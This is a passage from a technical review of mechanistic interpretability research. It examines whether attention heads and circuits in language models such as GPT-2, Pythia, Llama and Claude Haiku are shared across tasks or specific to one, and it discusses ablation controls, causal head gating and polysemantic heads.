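|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −44% | −79% | −52% |
| 4.4 | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | −35% | −28% | −43% |

Head 4.4 seems to detect sequences. When Lan and colleagues mixed months in the right order with numerals in the wrong order, the head attended from one month to another but not from one numeral to another. Head 7.11 moves information about the sequence to the last token, and head 9.1 attends mainly to the most recent member of the sequence. The MLP block in layer 9 appears to find the next member. The right answer usually emerges only after that block, and removing the block lowers the score by more than 90%.

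Head 9.1 also belongs to the greater-than circuit. In both circuits it attends from the last token to the latest number or year, so it may well do the same job. The role of head 0.1 is less clear. It is a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit, but these sequences contain no repeated months or numbers. It might respond to other repeated words, such as "born in", or it could be doing something else. We can't tell which from the size of the drop.

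Llama 2 7B has heads with similar roles to 4.4 and 9.1. To test whether its sequence heads also matter for other tasks, Lan and colleagues removed the heads of each sequence circuit and gave the model new problems:

| New problem | Failed without the sequence heads | Failed without random components |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that go up by 2 | 96–100% | 8% |
| Sequences that go up by 100 | 100% | 8% |
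| Two-digit addition | 98–100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 92–96% | 20% |

The model's loss of the second ability is much stronger evidence of a shared dependence than a list of common heads. It is weaker evidence for a shared sequence mechanism, because the full circuits contained 80 to 100 components and could include heads that the model needs for any text. To rule this out, the experimenters would also have to show that the model still handles tasks that don't involve numbers or sequences.

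### The same heads with a different rule

The indirect-object circuit supposedly works by ruling out the repeated name, which gives no answer if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, created such prompts by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". They also made prompts in which "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" in both cases, though less strongly than on the original prompts.

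Nainani and colleagues then tested the original 26-head circuit and searched for a new circuit for each kind of prompt. The table gives the average logit differences:

| Times "Mary" appears | Whole model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit did better than the whole model because the test mean-ablates every connection outside the circuit. The original circuit includes the connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but not those from the second "Mary", so it detects only the repeated "John" and suppresses the wrong answer. In the whole model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

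The new circuits use the same 26 heads as the original and keep all 110 of its connections, adding 10 when "Mary" appears twice or 20 when it appears three times. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one. But they also checked the rest of the model for additional name movers and S-inhibition heads and found none with a comparable effect. The new circuits kept about 77% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on its own task, so they probably leave something out.

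So two circuits can share all their heads even though the usual description of the algorithm fits only one of them. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still unclear. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 contributes, because it attends about twice as strongly to the first name in the prompt as to the second. GPT-2 small also did better when the right answer came first. But the words after the two names also differ (usually "and" after the first and a verb such as "went" after the second), which might explain the difference in attention.

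A circuit can contain the right heads and still fail if the connections between them are wrong. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used an automated method to build a circuit for the indirect-object task that contained at least 90% of the components in the published circuit, but its faithfulness was 0%. A similar circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

A shared head can also pass on different information in each task. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks that use different features of one head necessarily share that head. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two prompt styles for the same tasks and found that, on average, 73% of one class of task-related heads were the same for both. These heads also produced the same outputs for both styles, but when unrelated tasks shared a head, its outputs often differed. *Task Context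 Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) adds that a shared head's effect on later components may change with the task.

### More overlap does not always mean better transfer

A more direct test is to run one task's circuit on another task. *Circuit Compositions* did this for ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. The model was a small encoder-decoder trained only on such operations. The circuits consisted of individual activations within heads and MLP blocks, so they were much more fine-grained than lists of heads.

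Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Whether this is high depends on how large the circuits are. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $p$ of the activations have an expected Jaccard index of about $p/(2-p)$. The largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and the expected index for two random sets of that size is about 0.24. Chance levels would be lower for the smaller circuits, but an index of 0.20 may still be close to chance for some pairs.

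The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with scores between 0.36 and 0.42, but generally transferred less well to other tasks than circuits with lower overlap. Two circuits may share the activations that represent the string but differ in those that determine the order of the output.

Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. The swap and repeat circuits could both copy a string, but the copy circuit could not swap or repeat. The copy circuit is the smallest of the ten, and most of it also appears in the other circuits. This would make sense if copying is one step in the other operations. The Jaccard index can't show this asymmetry because it is the same whichever circuit comes first.

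A transfer score can be misleading when the answers to two tasks partly overlap. *Circuit Compositions* tested the copy circuit on swapping and found a faithfulness of 0.64 across all output symbols. But copying and swapping give the same symbols except at the two ends of the string. On only the symbols that differ, the score fell to 0.01, because the circuit was still copying.

Combining circuits sometimes produced an ability that neither had alone. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and then adds its last symbol again, but the union of the two circuits did so with 78% accuracy. This suggests that the model has some reusable parts, although the union was worse at copying than the repeat circuit alone (80% versus 90%).

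### Different circuits for the same computation

Two different circuits can work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target, as an induction head would.

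The researchers sorted words into four bands according to their frequency in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They used ACDC to find circuits for five Pythia models, with three separate samples of prompts for each condition. This gave 75 circuits. ACDC selects individual connections between components, so the Jaccard indices below compare connections rather than heads:

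| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared little more than a third of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band hardly overlapped more. Circuits also worked almost as well on the other bands as on their own. Someone with only one circuit per band could easily mistake the low overlap between bands for evidence that the model treats common and rare words differently.

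A further test started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred, compared with 81% in the smallest model. However, the gains match the entire accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report elsewhere that connections found in only one band contribute almost nothing. The added set probably included connections that some other bands shared, which would make the transfer less surprising. This problem doesn't affect the table's accuracy figures for whole circuits.

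On their own, the connections found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia 70M but only 14% in Pythia 1.4B. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% in every model above 70M. This is probably because larger models have several routes that can do the same job. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and small differences between prompts can determine which route survives.

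Previous-token and induction heads were especially common in the part of the circuits shared by all conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, the shared part included all 25 heads that showed the standard induction attention pattern. Attention sinks were much rarer there and more common among the connections that varied between bands. The shared part therefore looks like the familiar two-step copying mechanism.

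Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two methods, to show that their tests could detect a real difference. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or use a table it had memorised. In six models, removing later attention heads damaged only copying, and removing later MLP blocks damaged only use of the table. Circuits for the two methods had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their size and 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same method. The connections specific to one method did not help with the other.

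This control makes the main result much more convincing. In a second experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, circuits with different connections also transferred well between word frequencies. Neither experiment rules out differences at particular token positions or between features within one head.

The results also show that comparing one circuit per task, as in the comparison of names and colours, cannot establish how much of the difference between two tasks comes from the search itself. That would require repeated circuits for the same task. The search could therefore account for some of the seven heads that were not shared in GPT-2 Medium, although the separate tests of the inhibition and content gatherer heads support at least part of that difference.

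### Shared and specific heads in one behaviour

Some circuits contain both general and specific heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied heads that copy misleading context. For example, a model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt first says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Earlier work found that removing certain heads reduces this effect, and described these heads as largely specific to one relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

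Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations in Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped them into four families: associations (country and capital), attributes (banana and yellow), parts and wholes (finger and hand), and categories (sparrow and bird). For each relation, a search learned which heads to zero so that the model would favour the right answer, and the researchers kept the top 80 of 1,024. They measured the result as

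$$R = \frac{M_{\text{removed}} - M_{\text{misled}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{misled}}}$$

Here $M$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the misleading one. Suppose the misleading sentence lowers $M$ from 5 to 3. The recovery is 0.5 if removing the heads raises $M$ to 4, and 1.5 if it raises $M$ to 6. A recovery above 1 means that removing the heads more than cancels the effect of the misleading sentence.

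The results fell between what entirely relation-specific heads and entirely general heads would produce. A set of entirely specific heads found for capitals would do nothing for colours, while a set of entirely general heads would work equally well for both. Zheng and Shi subtracted the average recovery of all 19 sets on each relation, because some relations are easier than others. Sets scored +0.512 on their own relation, +0.069 on others in the same family and −0.054 on other families. The negative score means that the sets did slightly worse than average, not that they made the copying worse.

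To separate the general heads from the specific ones, they also searched for heads using all the relations together (the global set) and using one family at a time. Each set in this table contains 80 heads:

| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Global set | 1.464 |
| Set for one family | 1.306 |
| Set for one family, excluding global heads | 0.959 |
| Set for one relation | 1.404 |
| Heads most often found by the 19 separate searches | 1.350 |
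| Heads rarely found by those searches | 0.082 |

The separate searches repeatedly found the same effective heads, even though none of them targeted general ones. The global set shared an average of 40 heads with each family's set and about 33 with the set for a single relation, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi add that 75 of the 80 global heads appeared in at least one relation's set, but this is weaker evidence because about 63 would appear in at least one of 19 random sets of 80 heads.

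Some heads may be specific to one relation, despite the low score for rarely found heads. A head that helped with only one relation would turn up in few searches, and its average recovery across all relations would also be low. The +0.512 for matching relations suggests that such heads exist.

The researchers also divided the heads into separate global, family and subtype parts, where a subtype is a single relation. They removed different combinations of these parts and estimated how much each contributed to the change in $M$. The global part added about 2.9, the family part 1.0 and the subtype part 1.2. These effects were close to additive, since allowing the parts to interact barely improved the fit. The comparison favours the global part somewhat, because any head that qualified as global was excluded from the other two. The family and subtype parts still had clear effects, and a mixture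 of 80 heads from all three did better than 80 heads of any one kind.

Removing the global set left the model almost as good as before at completing facts without misleading context. Removing a set found for a single relation did more damage on average, probably because a search based on one relation also finds heads that the model normally uses to answer that kind of question. The global heads are less tied to particular facts, but in the main experiments, every prompt has a true statement followed by a question of the same form. The results therefore show that these heads are general across relations, but don't show how much they matter for other kinds of text.

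## Removing heads to test whether they are specific to a task

Removing a task's circuit and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks is a stronger test than counting shared heads. Li and Subramani did this with circuits for six tasks in five models. They found that removing another task's circuit usually hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

### The specificity gap

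The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without extra training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B. For each model and task, Li and Subramani followed these steps:

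1. Score every head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a contrast prompt that has a different answer. Keep the top 10% of components for each prompt.
2. Put a component in the task's circuit if it is in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.
3. Set the outputs of the whole circuit to zero, and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts from each of the six tasks.

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when the experimenter removes the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

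$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 90 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average. The gap is 60 points. If removing the other circuits also lowers it by 90 points on average, the gap is zero. The formula compares different circuits on the same task, so a task that is easily disrupted does not get a large gap for that reason alone.

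Removing many components may damage a model whichever ones they are. Li and Subramani therefore also removed a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They define a circuit's necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If a model normally scores 80%, but 60% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. A circuit can have high necessity and no specificity, because removing components that every task needs will lower the score more than removing random ones.

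### Large circuits were not specific

Li and Subramani scored the components with integrated gradients, the five-point averaging method described earlier, and with relevance patching, which uses a modified backward pass that treats some quantities, including attention weights, as fixed. Relevance patching can therefore miss a head that works by changing where later heads attend, as the S-inhibition heads do. Li and Subramani also repeated the test with individual MLP neurons, the single numbers an MLP block computes internally. Each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons.

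In this table, "recurring share" is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. It is a median over models and tasks, and the other figures are averages:

| Units | Scoring method | Recurring share | Necessity | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
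| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. The average gap of 5.4 points for relevance patching came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

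The last column checks whether the results depend on zeros putting the model in an unnatural state. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced each output with its average over contrast prompts. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97, so the low specificity is unlikely to come from using zeros in particular. But replacing many outputs with their averages at once can also disrupt a model, because no real text produces that combination.

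The two scoring methods often gave high scores to different components. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit therefore depended more on how the researchers scored the components than on which task they studied. This makes it hard to treat either method's list as a description of which components the model uses for each task, although both methods led to the same conclusion about specificity.

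### Mostly a result about MLP blocks

The low specificity of these circuits is weaker evidence about attention heads than it seems, because the circuits include nearly all of each model's MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the integrated-gradients circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Removing almost every MLP block should ruin performance on any task, so the gap in accuracy between removing one circuit and removing another could hardly be large. If removing either circuit reduces accuracy to its minimum, the gap can't show whether one was more important.

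The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so a random control set drawn from outside the circuit can't include as many. This makes the circuit's necessity figure hard to interpret. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares circuits with each other.

When Li and Subramani built each circuit from the top 5% of components instead of the top 10%, removing most circuits still harmed other tasks about as much as their own. But at 1%, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

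Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani tested shared and unshared components separately. For each pair of tasks, they removed either the components common to both circuits or those found in only one. For this test they used a stricter definition of a circuit, which required each component to be in the top 10% for every prompt. On every task except addition, removing the common components did the most damage. Removing components found in only one task's circuit generally harmed the other task at least as much as that task. But removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

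So a circuit can contain a task-specific part even if the circuit as a whole is not task-specific. This fits with Bair and colleagues' finding that zeroing five heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced maths scores far more than general scores. They looked for a few heads whose removal would hurt one ability, whereas Li and Subramani's circuits include everything that scored highly, generic or not.

### The three heads that all six tasks shared

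As noted earlier, the six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B have 14 MLP blocks and three heads in common. Each circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 of the model's 672 heads, so six random selections of that size would almost never have even one head in common. To see what the three heads do, Li and Subramani measured where they attended from the last token of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

| Head | Attention to the first token | Attention to the body of the prompt | Attention to the last token |
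|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% | 2% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% | 2% |

L4H10 is the attention sink mentioned earlier. L9H21 divides its attention between the first token and the body of the prompt. On the three multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads did.

L15H18, the most interesting of the three heads, gave more attention to the body of the prompt than 99.9% of heads did, and much of that attention went to the words that determine the answer. It gave 34% of its attention to the digits on addition, 47% to the words in the expression on logical expressions, and 47% to the names on indirect objects. A researcher who had studied only indirect objects could easily have called it a name head. Saying that it attends to the content that matters for the question would cover all three tasks, but that description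 is vague, and attention alone doesn't show what the head passes on.

Li and Subramani removed these three heads only along with the rest of the circuits that contain them. The heads scored highly on all six tasks, and removing the circuits did widespread damage, but the MLP blocks in those circuits could account for most of that damage.

### Neurons and features

Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that mattered changed from prompt to prompt. On average, a task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons identified for any one prompt. The circuit may therefore describe what the prompts have in common but not how the model answers each one.

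These circuits also varied widely in size, which affects the gap. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for colour questions had about 6,900 neurons, while the circuit for hard science questions had about 170. Removing the colour circuit might do more damage simply because it is larger. Size can't explain the result for the science questions, because removing their small circuit lowered accuracy on them more than removing the other tasks' circuits did, and most of those were much larger.

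Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy unchanged, an exception to the general result. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. The model still answered every prompt correctly without the 256 features in the circuit for indirect objects. But removing the top 10% of features for each individual prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the features common to all the prompts represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary by prompt.

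In other respects, features behaved much like neurons. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Features were slightly more consistent than neurons, with an average recurring share of 17.3% against 9.4%, mostly because of addition. Feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. So splitting the model into features didn't produce circuits that were both specific and consistent, at least in the one model tested.

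The two experiments examine neurons in MLP blocks and features of the residual stream after each layer. Attention heads might also contain task-specific parts, but neither experiment breaks heads into smaller parts to test this.

### A generic pattern without a generic need

A more direct test is to remove a set of heads with a known attention pattern and compare the damage across tasks. Xu ran this kind of test by removing previous-token heads, as described earlier. Accuracy on indirect objects fell by 82 points in Pythia 1B but rose by 6 in OLMo 1B and by 26 in OLMoE, so only Pythia 1B needed these heads for that task.

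A fourth task, not in the earlier table, was to continue a sequence of five items, such as days of the week or numbers. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy on it by 28 points in Pythia 1B and 57.6 points in OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by an average of only about 11 points on the three tasks other than indirect objects. This model therefore depended on heads with a very general attention pattern far more for one task than for the others.

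Xu ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over the task's own prompts, which may explain some of the small effects. The average preserves whatever those prompts share. In the greater-than task, this includes anything a previous-token head writes about "year" at the final token. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could do the task without the heads altogether.

The models also relied on different heads for the same task. For the task of identifying indirect objects, Xu selected name mover heads and S-inhibition heads by where they attended from the last token. Of these tests, removing the top five name movers did the most damage in OLMoE, while removing the top five S-inhibition heads did the most in OLMo 1B. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, even though these heads attended to the right name.

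OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the available MLP blocks. On three of the four tasks, removing its previous-token heads reduced accuracy more than removing the heads selected for the task. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, and the comparison removed eight previous-token heads but only five selected ones. For greater-than, accuracy fell by 6.0 points without the previous-token heads and by 4.6 without the selected ones, a small difference. OLMo 1B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, showed the same pattern on the people-and-cities task.

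### When random heads do as much harm

To check whether the selected heads mattered more than their neighbours, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, in the same numbers. Ten random draws gave an average and a standard deviation for each comparison. These examples show how much the control can change the interpretation:

| Model and task | Selected heads | Change without selected heads | Change without random heads |
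|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, greater-than | Attend to the start year | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OLMoE, indirect objects | Name movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMo 1B, indirect objects | S-inhibition heads | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| Pythia 1B, sequences | Favour the current token | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B, sequences | Favour the current token | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

The greater-than result is very clear, since removing random heads in the same layers had no effect. The 81-point loss in OLMo 1B is less conclusive, though it looks larger, because all five selected heads are in layer 0, where removing five random heads also did severe damage. Heads in the earliest layers process the input for all later layers, so a large loss from removing them is poor evidence that they are specific to a particular task.

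A control that uses a single random draw can also mislead. In Xu's companion paper, Pythia 1B continued repeated patterns of random tokens correctly only 4.05% of the time. Removing one random set of heads raised this to 36.05%. Eight further draws averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu could not find a consistent reason for the improvement. The first draw alone would have suggested that ordinary heads in these layers strongly suppress the ability.

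The controls for the previous-token heads are weaker than those in the table. The ten-draw comparison doesn't include these heads, many of which are in layers 0 to 3. Removing them from OLMoE lowered accuracy on repeated patterns by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for a single random control. Xu gives the same control figures for removing induction heads, but the induction sets contained only three or four heads, while the previous-token sets contained eight or nine. The control may therefore have removed too few heads for this comparison. A better control would probably not account for a loss as large as the 82 points in Pythia 1B, but the smaller effects are less certain.

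### Missing damage

The opposite problem is that removing important heads may do little visible harm because others can take their place. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small took over in this way, and Pythia 1B has similar redundancy. Removing its S-inhibition heads lowered indirect-object accuracy by 33 points, and removing its name movers raised it by 7. If these effects simply added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. It actually lowered accuracy by 53 points, and the model began to favour the wrong name. Testing either group alone would have underestimated how much the model relied on the two together.

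Accuracy can also miss damage. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy on indirect objects almost unchanged (+0.6 points), but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so the model still favored the right name, but by much less. Li and Subramani measured specificity with accuracy alone, so their test would have shown no effect if removing a circuit weakened every answer in one task without changing any of them.

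Removing a group of heads can also combine opposite effects. Of the five OLMo 1B heads that Xu selected for matching people to cities, three helped, one made almost no difference, and removing the fifth raised accuracy by 13 points. Xu sensibly recommends testing each head individually as well as the group. The group test is still needed because individual tests can't detect two heads that back each other up, as in Pythia 1B.

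### Learning which heads to switch off

A model with hundreds of heads has far too many combinations to test one by one. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead learned a setting for all the heads together. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged), and adjusted the gates while leaving the model's weights alone. The gates $G$ minimise

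$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ and $h$ identify the layer and head. The first term rewards the model for giving the right answer a high probability. The second pushes every gate towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. The function $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the logistic function, converts a gate into a number that can be positive or negative. Nam and colleagues limited its size so that the first term would dominate for any head that affected the answer.

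They fitted the gates without a push, and then twice more from that starting point, once in each direction. A head's role depends on how it responds:

| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | High | High |
| Interfering: it makes the task harder | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant: it makes little difference | High | Low |

The method needs no contrast prompts and works on answers of any length, including worked solutions to maths problems. It also accounts for interactions between heads, because the gates are fitted together. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on maths, commonsense questions and grammar tasks. Averaged over the models, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on maths, compared with 27.4% on commonsense questions and 25.6% on grammar. Switching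 off heads in order of their scores changed performance in the expected direction.

The roles were surprisingly unstable. Nam and colleagues fitted each model and task ten times from different random starting points. These are the percentages of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that counted as facilitating:

| Task | In at least one run | In all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 68.5% | 1.4% |
| Commonsense | 60.3% | 18.7% |
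| Maths | 75.0% | 25.3% |

They take this as evidence that the model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task. A head that is essential to one set may be irrelevant to another, which is the backup problem on a larger scale. Some of the variation may come from the fitting procedure, since different starting points can lead to different solutions. In either case, a single run can show that some set of heads is enough for a task, but not that the model needs those particular heads.

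### Keeping one ability and removing another

Causal head gating has the same limitation as other single-task methods, because it will label a head as facilitating whether one task needs it or all of them do. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version that uses two sets of prompts. They adjusted the gates to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{prompts to retain}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{prompts to forget})$$

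This rewards good answers on the retained prompts and bad answers on the others. In the published formula, the push towards 0 or 1 appears in both terms and cancels. Heads used for both kinds of prompt should stay on, because turning them off would also worsen answers on the retained prompts. Patching can miss such heads, whereas here they have to keep working.

The experiment tested whether Llama 3.2 3B Instruct uses different heads when it learns a task from examples than when it follows a written instruction. The six tasks were simple word conversions, such as finding an antonym, translating from English to French or forming a plural. For each task, one version of the prompt gave ten solved examples, and the other described the task and gave one example.

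Nam and colleagues trained the gates on five of the tasks and tested them on the sixth. The results for forming plurals, when that was the sixth task, were:

| What the gates were trained to retain | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 98% | 98% |
| Learning from examples | 92% | 0% |
| Following instructions | 0% | 21% |

The gates trained to retain learning from examples separated it almost perfectly from following the instruction. When the gates were trained to retain instruction following instead, the model lost the ability to learn from examples, but also most of its ability to follow the instruction. Of the six tasks, performance held up well on four when the gates retained learning from examples and on three when they retained instruction following. The two abilities seem to use partly separate heads, and how much these overlap depends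 on the task.

Testing the gates on a task not used to train them gives much stronger evidence than comparing two lists of heads, because the gates must have affected something common to the prompt format, not just knowledge of particular words. However, the method rewards the worst possible performance on the unwanted prompts. It might achieve this by leaving on a combination of heads that actively disrupts performance, so the heads it switched off may not be the ones that normally provide the ability. The experiment also measured only these word conversions, so a head that separates examples from instructions here could still matter for many other kinds of text.

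### Generalisation and editing

Li and Subramani point out that low specificity is a failure only if tasks are supposed to have separate circuits. Training may favour reusable operations, such as finding a relevant word and connecting it to another. Applying these familiar operations to unfamiliar material could be how models learn a new task from examples in the prompt. On this view, the components shared by many tasks deserve study in their own right.

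L15H18 fits this idea because it reads digits, logical terms or names depending on the prompt. The case is weaker for the shared MLP blocks, because neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions. Two tasks can therefore use the same block without using the same operation. Li and Subramani leave open whether a model that reuses more components generalises better.

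They also criticise earlier studies that treated shared heads as a sign of a shared algorithm. The criticism is fair for results based only on overlap, but less fair to Merullo and colleagues, who also tested the connections between heads.

The results also matter for model editing, which tries to change a particular fact or behaviour by altering a few weights. Some editing methods modify a whole weight matrix in an MLP block to change a single fact. If many tasks depend on that block, the edit may also affect unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani think their findings apply less directly to methods that adjust the model's activations along one direction without removing or rewriting a component.

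Removing a whole block is far more drastic than a typical edit, so these experiments don't show how large a typical edit's side effects would be. Editing single neurons might be more selective, since removing a task's neuron circuit harmed that task much more than removing another task's circuit did. But few of the important neurons are the same from one prompt to the next, so an edit based on one wording of a question could fail on another.

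## Heads that do several jobs or change with the task

Removing a head removes all of its functions. A head with three narrow, unrelated functions can therefore look generic, because removing it can harm three unrelated tasks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a head is important without showing which function it serves. A head's label can also be narrower than its function, as with the name movers.

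In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a likely example of each problem in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The HeadVis tool shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text, which can look very different from where it attends on one task's prompts.

### A line-width head with three functions

The head with several functions first appeared in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Claude Haiku 3.5 breaks lines when it continues text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were and whether the next word will fit. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42, so "tin" fits but "aluminum" needs a new line. One head that helps estimate the line width attends from each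 line break to an earlier one.

On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that this head also does two other things:

| Text | Where the head attends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | From a line break to an earlier one | End of one line to the end of the line before |
| Years | From the last three digits to the first | "776" to "1" in 1776 |
| Split words | From a later piece to an earlier one | "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" |

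These functions covered most of the examples examined. The subword merging heads in Llama 2 7B also join split words, so researchers could label this a line-width head in one study and a subword merging head in another.

Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so three apparent functions might be one. To check, Luger and colleagues selected the token pairs for which the head passed on the largest vectors, and collected its queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors.

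Luger and colleagues are therefore fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated functions. They don't treat the clusters as proof, because the directions with the most variation may have little effect on attention. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each function, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Nobody has done this for the line-width head.

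A head's function can have unexpected limits even when it is easy to recognise. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in one sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. This cut-off had not appeared in the examples from ordinary text.

### A multiple-choice head with a broader function

The other head came from a study of multiple-choice questions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked Claude Haiku 3.5 when World War II ended and gave it the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A small group of heads attended to the right option and passed on its letter. To find out why, they wrote the residual stream at each token as a sum of sparse features, which splits a head's attention score into one term for each pair of features:

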